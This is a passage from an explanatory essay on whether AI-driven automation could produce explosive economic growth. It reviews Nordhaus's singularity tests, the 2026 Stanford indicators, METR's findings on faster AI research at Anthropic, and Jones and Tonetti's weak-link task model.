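Computing power raises a similar problem, because automated researchers need it to run experiments as well as copies of themselves. If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments is well below 1, a million automated researchers would mostly wait for results, and software progress would soon depend on the supply of chips. No historical growth series contains information about this elasticity, but AI companies could measure it by giving comparable research teams very different amounts of computing power and seeing how much less the constrained teams achieve.

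*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the software feedback to the rest of the economy. In its model, research in one sector can make research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, help software researchers. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. Growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback, technological and economic, together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation with parameters based on recent AI progress. When AI does all the software research and automation elsewhere is only 5 percent, the singularity comes within six years.

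The five percent figure is far below the three-quarters threshold partly because the threshold uses one φ for the whole economy, while returns to research in computing have fallen much more slowly. On Jones's scale, the estimates that Davidson cited in 2021 are 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, compared with −2.1 for the US economy. Growth can therefore explode in a small part of the economy with mild diminishing returns, even when it would not in the economy as a whole, and then raise growth in other sectors. How much it raises growth elsewhere depends on bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, which is a strong condition.

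Explosive progress in software would not automatically speed up growth in world output. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not have that effect. In a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, machines do all the research but making goods still takes human labour, and growth slows down if φ on Jones's scale is below zero. Davidson's main reply is that working out how to automate production is a research task, so automated researchers could remove the need for human labour. They would still need time to build and test the robots and to build the factories that make them.

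## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity in modern data

If machines were starting to replace workers on the scale Davidson describes, national accounts should show it before growth became explosive. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) worked out which statistics should change, and in which direction, then looked for those changes in US data. He uses "singularity" more loosely than mathematicians do, to mean the date when growth passes 20 percent a year. His method tests a mechanism in the present economy instead of extending a curve from the past, so it doesn't need ancient population figures.

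### Demand and supply

Nordhaus considers two ways in which fast-improving information technology could speed up growth across the economy. One is through changes in what people buy. Suppose productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information goods and by 1 percent in everything else. Overall growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending. As information goods get cheaper, people buy more of them, but their share of spending rises only if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods is above 1. In that case, the share rises toward 100 percent and overall growth toward 10 percent. If the elasticity is below 1, spending shifts to things that have stayed expensive, such as haircuts and nursing, and growth falls toward 1 percent. The economist William Baumol described this second case in the 1960s.

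Even if spending shifts toward the fastest-growing sectors, overall growth can't exceed the growth of the fastest one, so demand alone can't make it accelerate forever. In the US data, industries with the fastest price declines have instead lost a little of their share of spending, which lowers overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The supply side has no such ceiling, because machines help to produce more machines. Nordhaus writes output as

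Y = F(A × K, L),

where K is capital, L is labour, and A is the quality of capital, such as the computing power a dollar buys. Output then grows at the rate

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L.

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, A × K, rises by 1 percent. In competitive markets it equals capital's share of income. Capital grows at the rate s × Y/K minus depreciation, where s is the share of output that people invest.

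The outcome depends on how α changes, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The table assumes that A improves by 10 percent a year, labour is constant, and α starts at 30 percent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | falls toward zero | falls toward zero |
| Exactly 1 | stays at 30 percent | 4.3 percent a year |
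| Above 1 | rises toward 100 percent | rises without limit |

Capital's share of income, α, rises very slowly if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is only slightly above 1. The ratio α/(1 − α) rises in proportion to effective capital per worker raised to the power 1 − 1/σ. With σ = 1.25, that power is 0.2, and moving capital's share from 30 to 80 percent takes a 71,000-fold increase in effective capital per worker. With σ = 2, it takes an 87-fold increase. If effective capital grows by about 15 percent a year, the move takes about 75 years with σ = 1.25 and about 30 years with σ = 2.

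Nordhaus simulated the case with σ = 1.25. Growth stays unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages are also growing by 200 percent a year in year 80, although workers by then receive a tiny share of income. As Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The acceleration comes entirely from capital's growing weight.

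The model has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Once capital does nearly everything, output per unit of capital rises by 10 percent a year, and so does the part of capital's growth rate that comes from investment. When a growth rate itself grows exponentially, the level grows doubly exponentially but stays finite at every date. For output to become infinite at a finite date, technology (A) would also have to respond to output, as it does in Roodman's model.

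### The tests and their results

Nordhaus derived six supply-side tests from the model. The table lists them after the demand-side test. The results come from the article's manuscript version, whose data end between 2012 and 2015. The last column shows when growth would pass 20 percent a year if the trend continued.

| What should appear | US data | Period | Verdict | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
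| Spending shifts toward goods whose prices fall fastest | Spending shares by industry | About two decades | Negative | none |
| 1. Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Varies | Ambiguous: close to 1 | none |
| 2. Faster productivity growth | Total factor productivity | 1890–2014 | Negative: peaked in the 1950s, 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | none |
| 3. Rising capital share | All income except labour compensation | 1948–2015 | Positive: up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
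| 4. Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Quality-adjusted private capital | Since 1960 | Negative: slow fall overall | none |
| 5. Rising information share of capital | Value of private assets | 1960–2012 | Positive, though computers' share fell recently | More than a century away |
| 6. Hidden productivity gains | Productivity outside information technology | To 2014 | Negative | none |

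The second test uses total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and more hours of work don't explain. With the sixth test, Nordhaus answered an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that Silicon Valley's gains don't show up in the statistics. Nordhaus agreed that the accounts understate growth in some sectors. But if firms were buying computers and software much better than the accounts recorded, industries that use them would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would accelerate. Nordhaus found that it had not accelerated.

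Two of the six results favour acceleration. Hanson counts the other four as rejections, but Nordhaus calls the first ambiguous. Nordhaus found that information capital substitutes for other inputs with an elasticity above 1, except perhaps for equipment since 2000. For capital as a whole, he couldn't distinguish the elasticity from 1, the value that separates steady growth from acceleration.

The projected date of 2100 comes from the simulation, in which growth passes 20 percent when capital's share passes 80 percent. A share of around 40 percent that rises by 0.47 percentage points a year reaches 80 percent in about 85 years. The calculation assumes that all of the recent rise reflects machines doing more of the work. Nordhaus warns that the measured share also includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of the self-employed, and that some economists attribute much of the rise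 to housing or measurement errors.

The fourth test is the weakest, because its sign depends on whether capital is adjusted for quality. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio of capital to output rises with the adjustment. Without it, the ratio eventually falls, because each machine produces more and more.

### What the negative results rule out

Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". His data support only the narrower claim that the US economy was not visibly moving along the gradual path in his model by about 2015. On that path, the elasticity stays constant and the capital share rises for decades before growth takes off.

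AI could change the elasticity itself. Estimates from the late twentieth century describe how well tractors, machine tools and spreadsheets replaced people, and contain no information about a machine that can do any job a person can. In Davidson's account, such a machine abruptly raises capital's exponent from 0.3 to 0.9, and Nordhaus's tests would have been negative the year before. A test for accelerating growth would probably also have been negative in England in the 1790s, shortly before productivity growth increased. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity grew by a steady 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, after which growth rose to 5 percent a decade.

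A rise in capital's share is weak evidence of an approaching singularity, because the share can also rise when firms gain market power or house prices go up, and neither leads to explosive growth.

### The indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) revives the exercise with 12 US indicators, updated monthly. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the information share of capital. It drops the capital–output ratio because the expected direction is unclear, and the other two tests because they lack timely estimates. The new indicators include electricity generation and interest rates. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer and so see less reason to save. Another new indicator measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain.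 A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines with no human labour at any stage.

| Evidence of transformation, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
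| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of output per hour; energy use; capital's share through the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest-scoring industry |

Two months earlier, the count was two strong, three mild and seven neutral, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The Lab did not consider either count decisive evidence.

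For each indicator, the Lab fits a straight-line trend to the years up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates the range of values that chance alone would produce afterwards. It counts values above the 95th percentile as strong evidence, and values from the 80th to the 95th as mild. But it holds the trend flat from 2010 in these simulations, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before 2010 will eventually leave the simulated range. Both strong indicators are continuing old upward trends. They may still be signs of the slow substitution of capital for labour that Nordhaus's model predicts, but they don't show that anything changed when modern AI arrived.

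If there were no real change, two or three of the 12 indicators would reach at least the 80th percentile by chance. Six did, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the indicators are related because several measure the same build-up of software and computers.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab no longer tracks the overall elasticity, but there is some evidence about substitution within occupations. In payroll records from 25,000 firms, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages the gap is small, with annual growth of 1.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. The cause is disputed. The Lab cites one study that attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work, and another that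 found the same age pattern in Denmark but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

### An investment boom without faster productivity

Output can grow faster because firms are building data centres, or because firms and workers are producing more with what they already have. Only the second is a gain in productivity, and it can last after the building stops. The building is under way, with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together investing $226 billion in 2024 and forecasting a total of $755 billion for 2026. The increase over those two years equals somewhat under 2 percent of US output. It adds less than that to US growth, because the companies import many of the chips and build some of the data centres abroad.

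Output per hour doesn't separate the two cases cleanly, since it also rises when each worker has more equipment. If capital's exponent is 0.35, a 3 percent increase in capital per worker raises output per hour by about 1 percent even if efficiency doesn't improve. Total factor productivity excludes that effect. It grew by 1.5 percent in the United States in 2024 but only 0.8 percent in 2025, according to *Economic Growth and the AI Revolution*. This slowdown during a surge of investment suggests a boom in spending so far, although one year's figure is noisy.

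In February, the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, while Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued that the takeoff had become visible (Fortune, 2026). A revision had cut the estimate of jobs added in the US in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing, which implied more output per worker. But the lab's tracker still rated productivity growth as neutral in July.

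Slok allowed for a delay between adopting AI and seeing its effects, which economists call a J-curve, because firms may spend years reorganising and training staff before output rises. The previous computer boom shows that faster growth may not follow. In the early 2000s, information equipment's share of all equipment was at today's level. It then fell until about 2015, and growth did not take off.

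### How early a test could succeed

Productivity statistics would confirm explosive growth quickly but give little warning of it. If annual productivity growth varies by about one percentage point around its average, the years are independent, and the observer knows the old average, then a test that is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not growth has changed, needs about 43 years of data to detect a lasting rise of half a point. Detecting a rise of one point takes about 11 years, and a rise of three points takes little more than one year.

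Research progress might provide an earlier signal, since AI can speed up AI research long before it changes the whole economy. How much earlier depends on the size of each software improvement. The table shows what Li and colleagues calculated, at a 5 percent error rate, for an observer who already knows the starting pace and the strength of any acceleration. The times are averages for when progress really is accelerating.

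| Each improvement makes software | Improvements needed | Months until the decision | Software is better by then | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent better | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6 times | 10.1 |
| 10 percent better | 30 | 11.4 | 17 times | 5.6 |
| twice as good | 9 | 17.3 | 512 times | 1.7 |
| ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000 times | 0.3 |

Many small improvements give an earlier warning than a few large ones because they provide more waiting times to compare. If progress is accelerating, each improvement raises the logarithm of the pace by a fixed step, so after n improvements the logarithm is n steps higher than it would be under steady progress. The information each waiting time provides for telling the two cases apart grows with the square of that difference, so the total grows with n³ times the square of the step. An acceleration half as strong therefore takes about 1.6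 times as many improvements to detect.

Real observers are worse off. If they don't know the initial pace, they probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements again, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If they don't know the strength of the acceleration either, no fixed number of observations guarantees a useful test, since a sufficiently weak acceleration looks like steady progress. They also have to decide what counts as one improvement, because a laboratory's records contain experiments, manuscripts and model releases of very unequal importance.

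Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback also widens the range of possible waits. Li and colleagues used one published range for r, the ratio that must exceed 1 for software to explode, which puts it between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90 percent probability. Under a distribution matching that range, the probability of an explosion is 74 percent. If one does happen, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 give extremely long waits. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast, but they show that several years without an explosion would not rule out a later one.

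### Measuring the feedback directly

Instead of waiting for a decision between two fixed alternatives, a laboratory could estimate the strength of the feedback as it goes. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose tracking the slope

p = percentage change in the speed of improvement / percentage change in capability,

over a moving window of recent data. With capability I and speed dI/dt, this is the exponent in dI/dt = a × I^p, so p equals 1 + B. If p stays at 1.2 or more and capability is growing by 50 percent a year, the rule 1/(B × g) puts the singularity at most ten years away. If p stays at or below 1 and a is bounded, there is no singularity.

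The slope is hard to measure with precision because it depends on changes in a rate of change. If capability rises by 50 percent during the window, the speed of improvement rises by 50 percent when p = 1 and by 63 percent when p = 1.2. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure a difference of about 8 percent in speed, using benchmark scores that jump whenever a company releases a model.

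Capability also has no natural unit, which is a deeper problem. A score that runs 1, 2, 4, 8 gives p = 1, but its logarithm rises in equal steps and gives p = 0, and other rescalings would put p above 1. Jafari and colleagues address this by defining capability through the error rates on a fixed set of tasks, each compared with the lowest error possible on that task. But that score reaches a finite maximum when every error rate is at its lowest, so it can't become infinite however capable AI becomes. Output comes closer to having a natural unit, since a dollar of output can buy more machines, but it responds much later.

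### Two paths that look alike

Even a perfect measurement of past growth would not settle whether it leads to a singularity. If dy/dt is proportional to y × log y, growth is doubly exponential and y is finite at every date. Ord points out that raising the logarithm to any power above 1, even 1.001, produces a singularity.

In this example, the power is 1.1, and both paths start at log y = 1 with growth of 3 percent a year.

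| Year | Growth, y × log y | Growth, y × (log y)^1.1 | Gap between the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | none |
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 7.4% | 8.5% | 11% |
| 50 | 13.4% | 17.9% | 82% |

After 20 years the levels differ by 3.5 percent, which a single recession could hide. An analyst could bring the two curves even closer by adjusting the first one's starting level and growth rate. Yet only the second curve ever becomes infinite, in year 333.

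The distinction between the singular and doubly exponential paths matters less for most forecasts than it seems. Growth passes 30 percent a year in year 63 on the singular path and in year 77 on the other. By year 333 the level on the doubly exponential path has grown by a factor with more than 9,500 digits, so physical limits would have stopped growth on both paths long before then.

The distinction matters for anyone who infers a singularity from a fitted exponent. When economists write dy/dt as a power of y, they exclude any growth path between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord objects that this exclusion comes from the choice of formula. If the true relationship is unknown, it might well be y × log y, which falls between the two, and a power slightly above 1 would fit the early data about equally well.

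### Faster AI research at Anthropic

The most direct recent evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

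Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

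METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they are confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

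This is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, which is the first step in the software feedback loop that Davidson and others have modelled, but it doesn't measure the strength of the whole loop. With the exponent of 0.39 in Li and colleagues' illustration, the pace of progress doubles once software has become about six times better, and then keeps doubling at shorter intervals. A set of research tools that raised every employee's productivity once would also double the pace, but the pace would then stay at the new level. A single doubling is consistent with both explanations, so to distinguish them METR would need to see whether the pace doubles again, and after how much further progress. The index also has no natural unit, so twice as many points a year need not mean twice the growth rate of any standard economic measure.

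AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding covers only well-specified tasks. A computer can check the answers to such tasks, but it cannot check much of the work done in the economy this way. METR measured the pace of research at one company and did not study its effect on output.

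## Jones and Tonetti on past automation and the tasks that hold growth back

The effect of faster AI research on output depends on the work that AI cannot yet do. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled AI as the latest form of automation and argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. To quantify this idea, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated how much US growth since 1950 came from automation, then simulated the growth that further automation would bring. Growth accelerates in their simulations, but if automation continues as before, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend.

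### Why infinite output of one task is not enough

In a task model, output combines many tasks, and either machines or workers can do each one. Machines take over a task when they become cheaper than workers. Jones and Tonetti call the slowest tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to another 1993 paper by Kremer, named after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

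Suppose there are two equally weighted tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. If both amounts are 1, output is 1. Ten times as much of the first task raises output to 1.82. An infinite amount makes the first term zero and leaves Y = 1/0.5 = 2, so infinite output of one task only doubles the total.

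For any group of tasks, infinite output multiplies the total by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the group's share of all spending and σ is the elasticity between tasks. The table gives the increase in total output.

| Tasks with infinite output | Share, s | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour, at a third of output | 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
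| Half of all inputs | 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, count cognitive labour as a third of output, and find that replacing all of it raises output by 19 percent. According to Conversable Economist, Jones gets the same increase in an article published this summer, but counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when the elasticity is 0.2.

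These gains are too low as a forecast because the formula holds every other input fixed, which leaves the cognitive workers whom AI replaces idle. If they instead moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would rise from 19 to 48 percent (with σ = 0.3, and cognitive labour, manual labour and capital each earning a third of output). Retraining would take time, and many people would be worse at their new work, so the true figure probably lies in between.

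When machines can do every task, output becomes M × K, where K is capital and M is its productivity. Labour then no longer limits growth, because an economy can build more machines without needing more people. If output also funds research that raises M, growth leads to a singularity, as in Davidson's case where capital fully replaces labour.

### What the US data measure

Jones and Tonetti need three facts about each sector: how fast its productivity grew, how much of its income went to capital, and how many of its tasks machines did. The first two come from official US accounts, which cover private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and the computer, car, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

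There are no official data on how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list, for each sector, 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, and to estimate how automated each task was at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

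When machines take over a task, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes labour more productive. With σ = 0.3, this effect adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year. Labour productivity in private business grew by 2.3 percent a year by the paper's measure, so people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth together contributed about −0.1 percent a year. To account for the 1.2 percent annual growth in total factor productivity, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

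The "at least" depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are easy for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as walking, are hard for machines. They have not tested the assumption against data on individual tasks.

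How much growth came from automation depends on whether the definition includes later improvements in the machines. A firm switches to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing, and the gain comes as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti therefore calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Growth in total factor productivity would have been 87 percent lower. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but the tasks left to people would have held output back. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, whereas it actually rose from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023.

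The equivalent loss is 28 percent in farming since 1950. In the industries whose records start in 1987, it ranges from 20 percent for computers to 57 percent for cars. All these figures exclude growth from using more equipment or working more hours.

The 87 percent is sensitive to both of the least certain inputs:

| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
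|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' minimum lead over people, points a year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation | 57% | 87% | 134% | none given |

A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last column is more damaging, because if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the accounts no longer show that machines improved noticeably faster than people. That removes the evidence that automation was the main source of growth. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti attributed essentially all productivity growth to automation and called their reliance on ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. A month later they attributed "around half" to automation, according to Balsinde (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave. The 87 percent estimate dates from March.

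### What sets the parameters of the forecast

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, which produces ideas. These ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again.

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 | Published estimates for capital and labour |
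| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 or 9.5 points a year | US accounts and ChatGPT, for private business or the computer industry |
| How machines' ability varies between tasks | A curve | Capital's share and the automated share of tasks in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023 |
| Returns parameter, φ | −2 | Bloom and colleagues |
| People's improvement at their tasks | 0.5% a year | Judgement |
| Share of tasks that machines can never do | 3%, zero or below zero | Chosen to illustrate three outcomes |

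A review of many studies puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two more recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms can rely less on the tasks people perform and can also use machines for new tasks, and the published estimates include both responses. They also note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. With an elasticity above 1, the share should have risen. The fall supports a value below 1, but it doesn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.5.

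The final row of the table has no historical basis, because the curve fitted to the years since 1950 describes the tasks that machines have already taken over. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that this curve does not determine what happens to the last few tasks.

### How soon growth becomes large

If the private business pattern continues, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. The three assumptions about the last tasks give almost the same path for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, so weak links only delay the explosion in that case. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, weak links prevent an explosion, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

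The third possibility is that the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. Whether growth then explodes depends on the total strength of the feedback, Φ, which is approximately

Φ = (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output.

For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or roughly 1, and the full calculation gives 0.95. If population is growing, growth explodes when Φ is 1 or more. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of population. With population growing at 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads to steady growth of 19 percent a year, and a Φ of 0.90 leads to 9 percent.

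The estimate is so close to the threshold for explosive growth that the data cannot determine which side the economy is on. By the approximate formula, growth would explode if machines took over 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent, or if the elasticity were 0.32 instead of 0.3. The January draft's parameters were on the explosive side. The difference matters little for this century because growth takes so long to approach its final path in either case.

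The second simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, and growth passes 30 percent only in the last few years before that. Income takes nearly 40 years to become infinite in the simulation, compared with about 23 years under the rule of 1/(B × g), with Φ − 1 in place of B. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slower explosion to weak links, although the rule is only a rough approximation here because more than one quantity changes over time in their model.

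Jones (2026) revised both simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides for a talk in May. In the revised versions, income in 2060 is 15 percent above trend if past patterns continue, and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers.

Neither version of the fast simulation matches the economy so far. In both, growth starts at more than twice the usual US rate and would be around 5 percent by now. The simulation is best read as showing what could follow a break that has not yet appeared in national output. On that reading, its dates would move later.

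Once machines do everything, the model becomes the hyperbolic equation. With φ = −2, ideas eventually grow a third as fast as capital (K), and in the private business calibration machine productivity grows 4.13 times as fast as ideas. Output is then proportional to K^2.38 and its growth rate to K^1.38, so the feedback exponent is 1.38/2.38, or 0.58. This is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 from 12,000 years of output, but the computer calibration gives 0.77 by the same steps, and both calibrations depend on ChatGPT's estimates of automation.

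### From partial automation to AI workers

US growth stayed steady through the spread of electricity, engines and computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its user's productivity has risen far less. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, meaning the tasks that hold growth back.

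The same pattern appears on a small scale within individual jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. Jones contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose wages could fall because AI may take over every task in the job.

This is good evidence about what happens when machines do part of the work, but much weaker evidence about AI that can learn any task. Even if the elasticity between tasks stayed at 0.3, such AI could still remove the limit on growth, because people would no longer have to do any of the tasks.

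Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues against Jones and Tonetti that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. It also objects that the US series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. It predicts robots with general human abilities around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building.

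The elasticity would still matter somewhat in a fully automated economy. If it is low, the tasks that machines do worst limit the productivity of all the others, so an economy with superb software and mediocre robots would grow mostly at the pace at which its robots improve. The prediction for 2030 also assumes that progress in cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. Self-driving cars give reason to doubt that this will happen quickly, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency in 2005.

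Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, lists features that the model lacks. In the model, ideas improve all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas companies would direct research at the tasks that hold them back. The model has no separate stock of AI workers that investment could enlarge. It does not distinguish AI research from other research, so AI cannot specifically speed up its own improvement. It also assumes that AI leaves the productivity of research effort unchanged.

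The point about directed research is weaker than it looks, because companies have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes their efforts. The omission of AI workers and self-improvement is more serious, because the data since 1950 could not have revealed their effect. Coey accepts that "it takes a model to beat a model" but does not offer one.

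Whether people run out of work depends on how complex tasks can get. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) assumes that advancing technology automates ever more complex tasks. If complexity has no upper limit and enough very complex tasks exist, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. Records of past automation don't include those very complex tasks.

### The case for explosive growth

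Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks, so Jones and Tonetti's slow tasks are already gone. They ask how fast the economy would then grow. They measure the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth from the previous maximum of world output, so that a recovery after a disaster does not count.

Jones and Tonetti argue that if output rises in proportion to a power β of the inputs that people can accumulate, growth is hyperbolic when β exceeds 1 minus the returns to research. They take 0.32 for those returns from Bloom and colleagues, so the threshold is 0.68. This is slightly lower than the three-quarters threshold in Davidson's account because it uses a less pessimistic estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI did people's work, β would be close to 1, since a second identical set of machines and AI workers should produce about as much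 as the first.

Another argument needs no technological progress at all. If firms can buy AI workers, the labour force grows as fast as investment allows. With labour's exponent at 0.7, the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year when

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at about $15,000. They get this by dividing the computation that a human brain performs in a year, taken as about 3 × 10²² operations, by the 2 × 10¹⁸ that a dollar of hardware can perform. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, which many countries have reached.

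The result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure, which covers computing but not the robot body that much of the economy's work requires. If an AI worker able to do an average job cost $50,000 in total, the saving rate would have to be 46 percent. At $150,000, people would have to save everything they produced. Hardware may get cheaper, which would lower the required saving rate, and people might save more if machines earned higher returns.

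Their remaining argument is that automating many tasks in a short period would raise output steeply, even if growth later slowed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output could jump this way only if machines quickly took over the last tasks done by humans.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and find none decisive. They accept that land, energy and other inputs that are hard to expand could limit growth, but say that those who raise these limits rarely calculate how low they are. This is a fair criticism of claims that explosive growth is impossible, but it does not make such growth likely, because an unmeasured limit could still be low. If output grew 30 percent a year, it would increase tenfold in about nine years, and the energy supply would have to grow nearly as fast unless production became much less energy-intensive. Jones and Tonetti's model also leaves out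 land and energy, so it may be too optimistic about growth after full automation.

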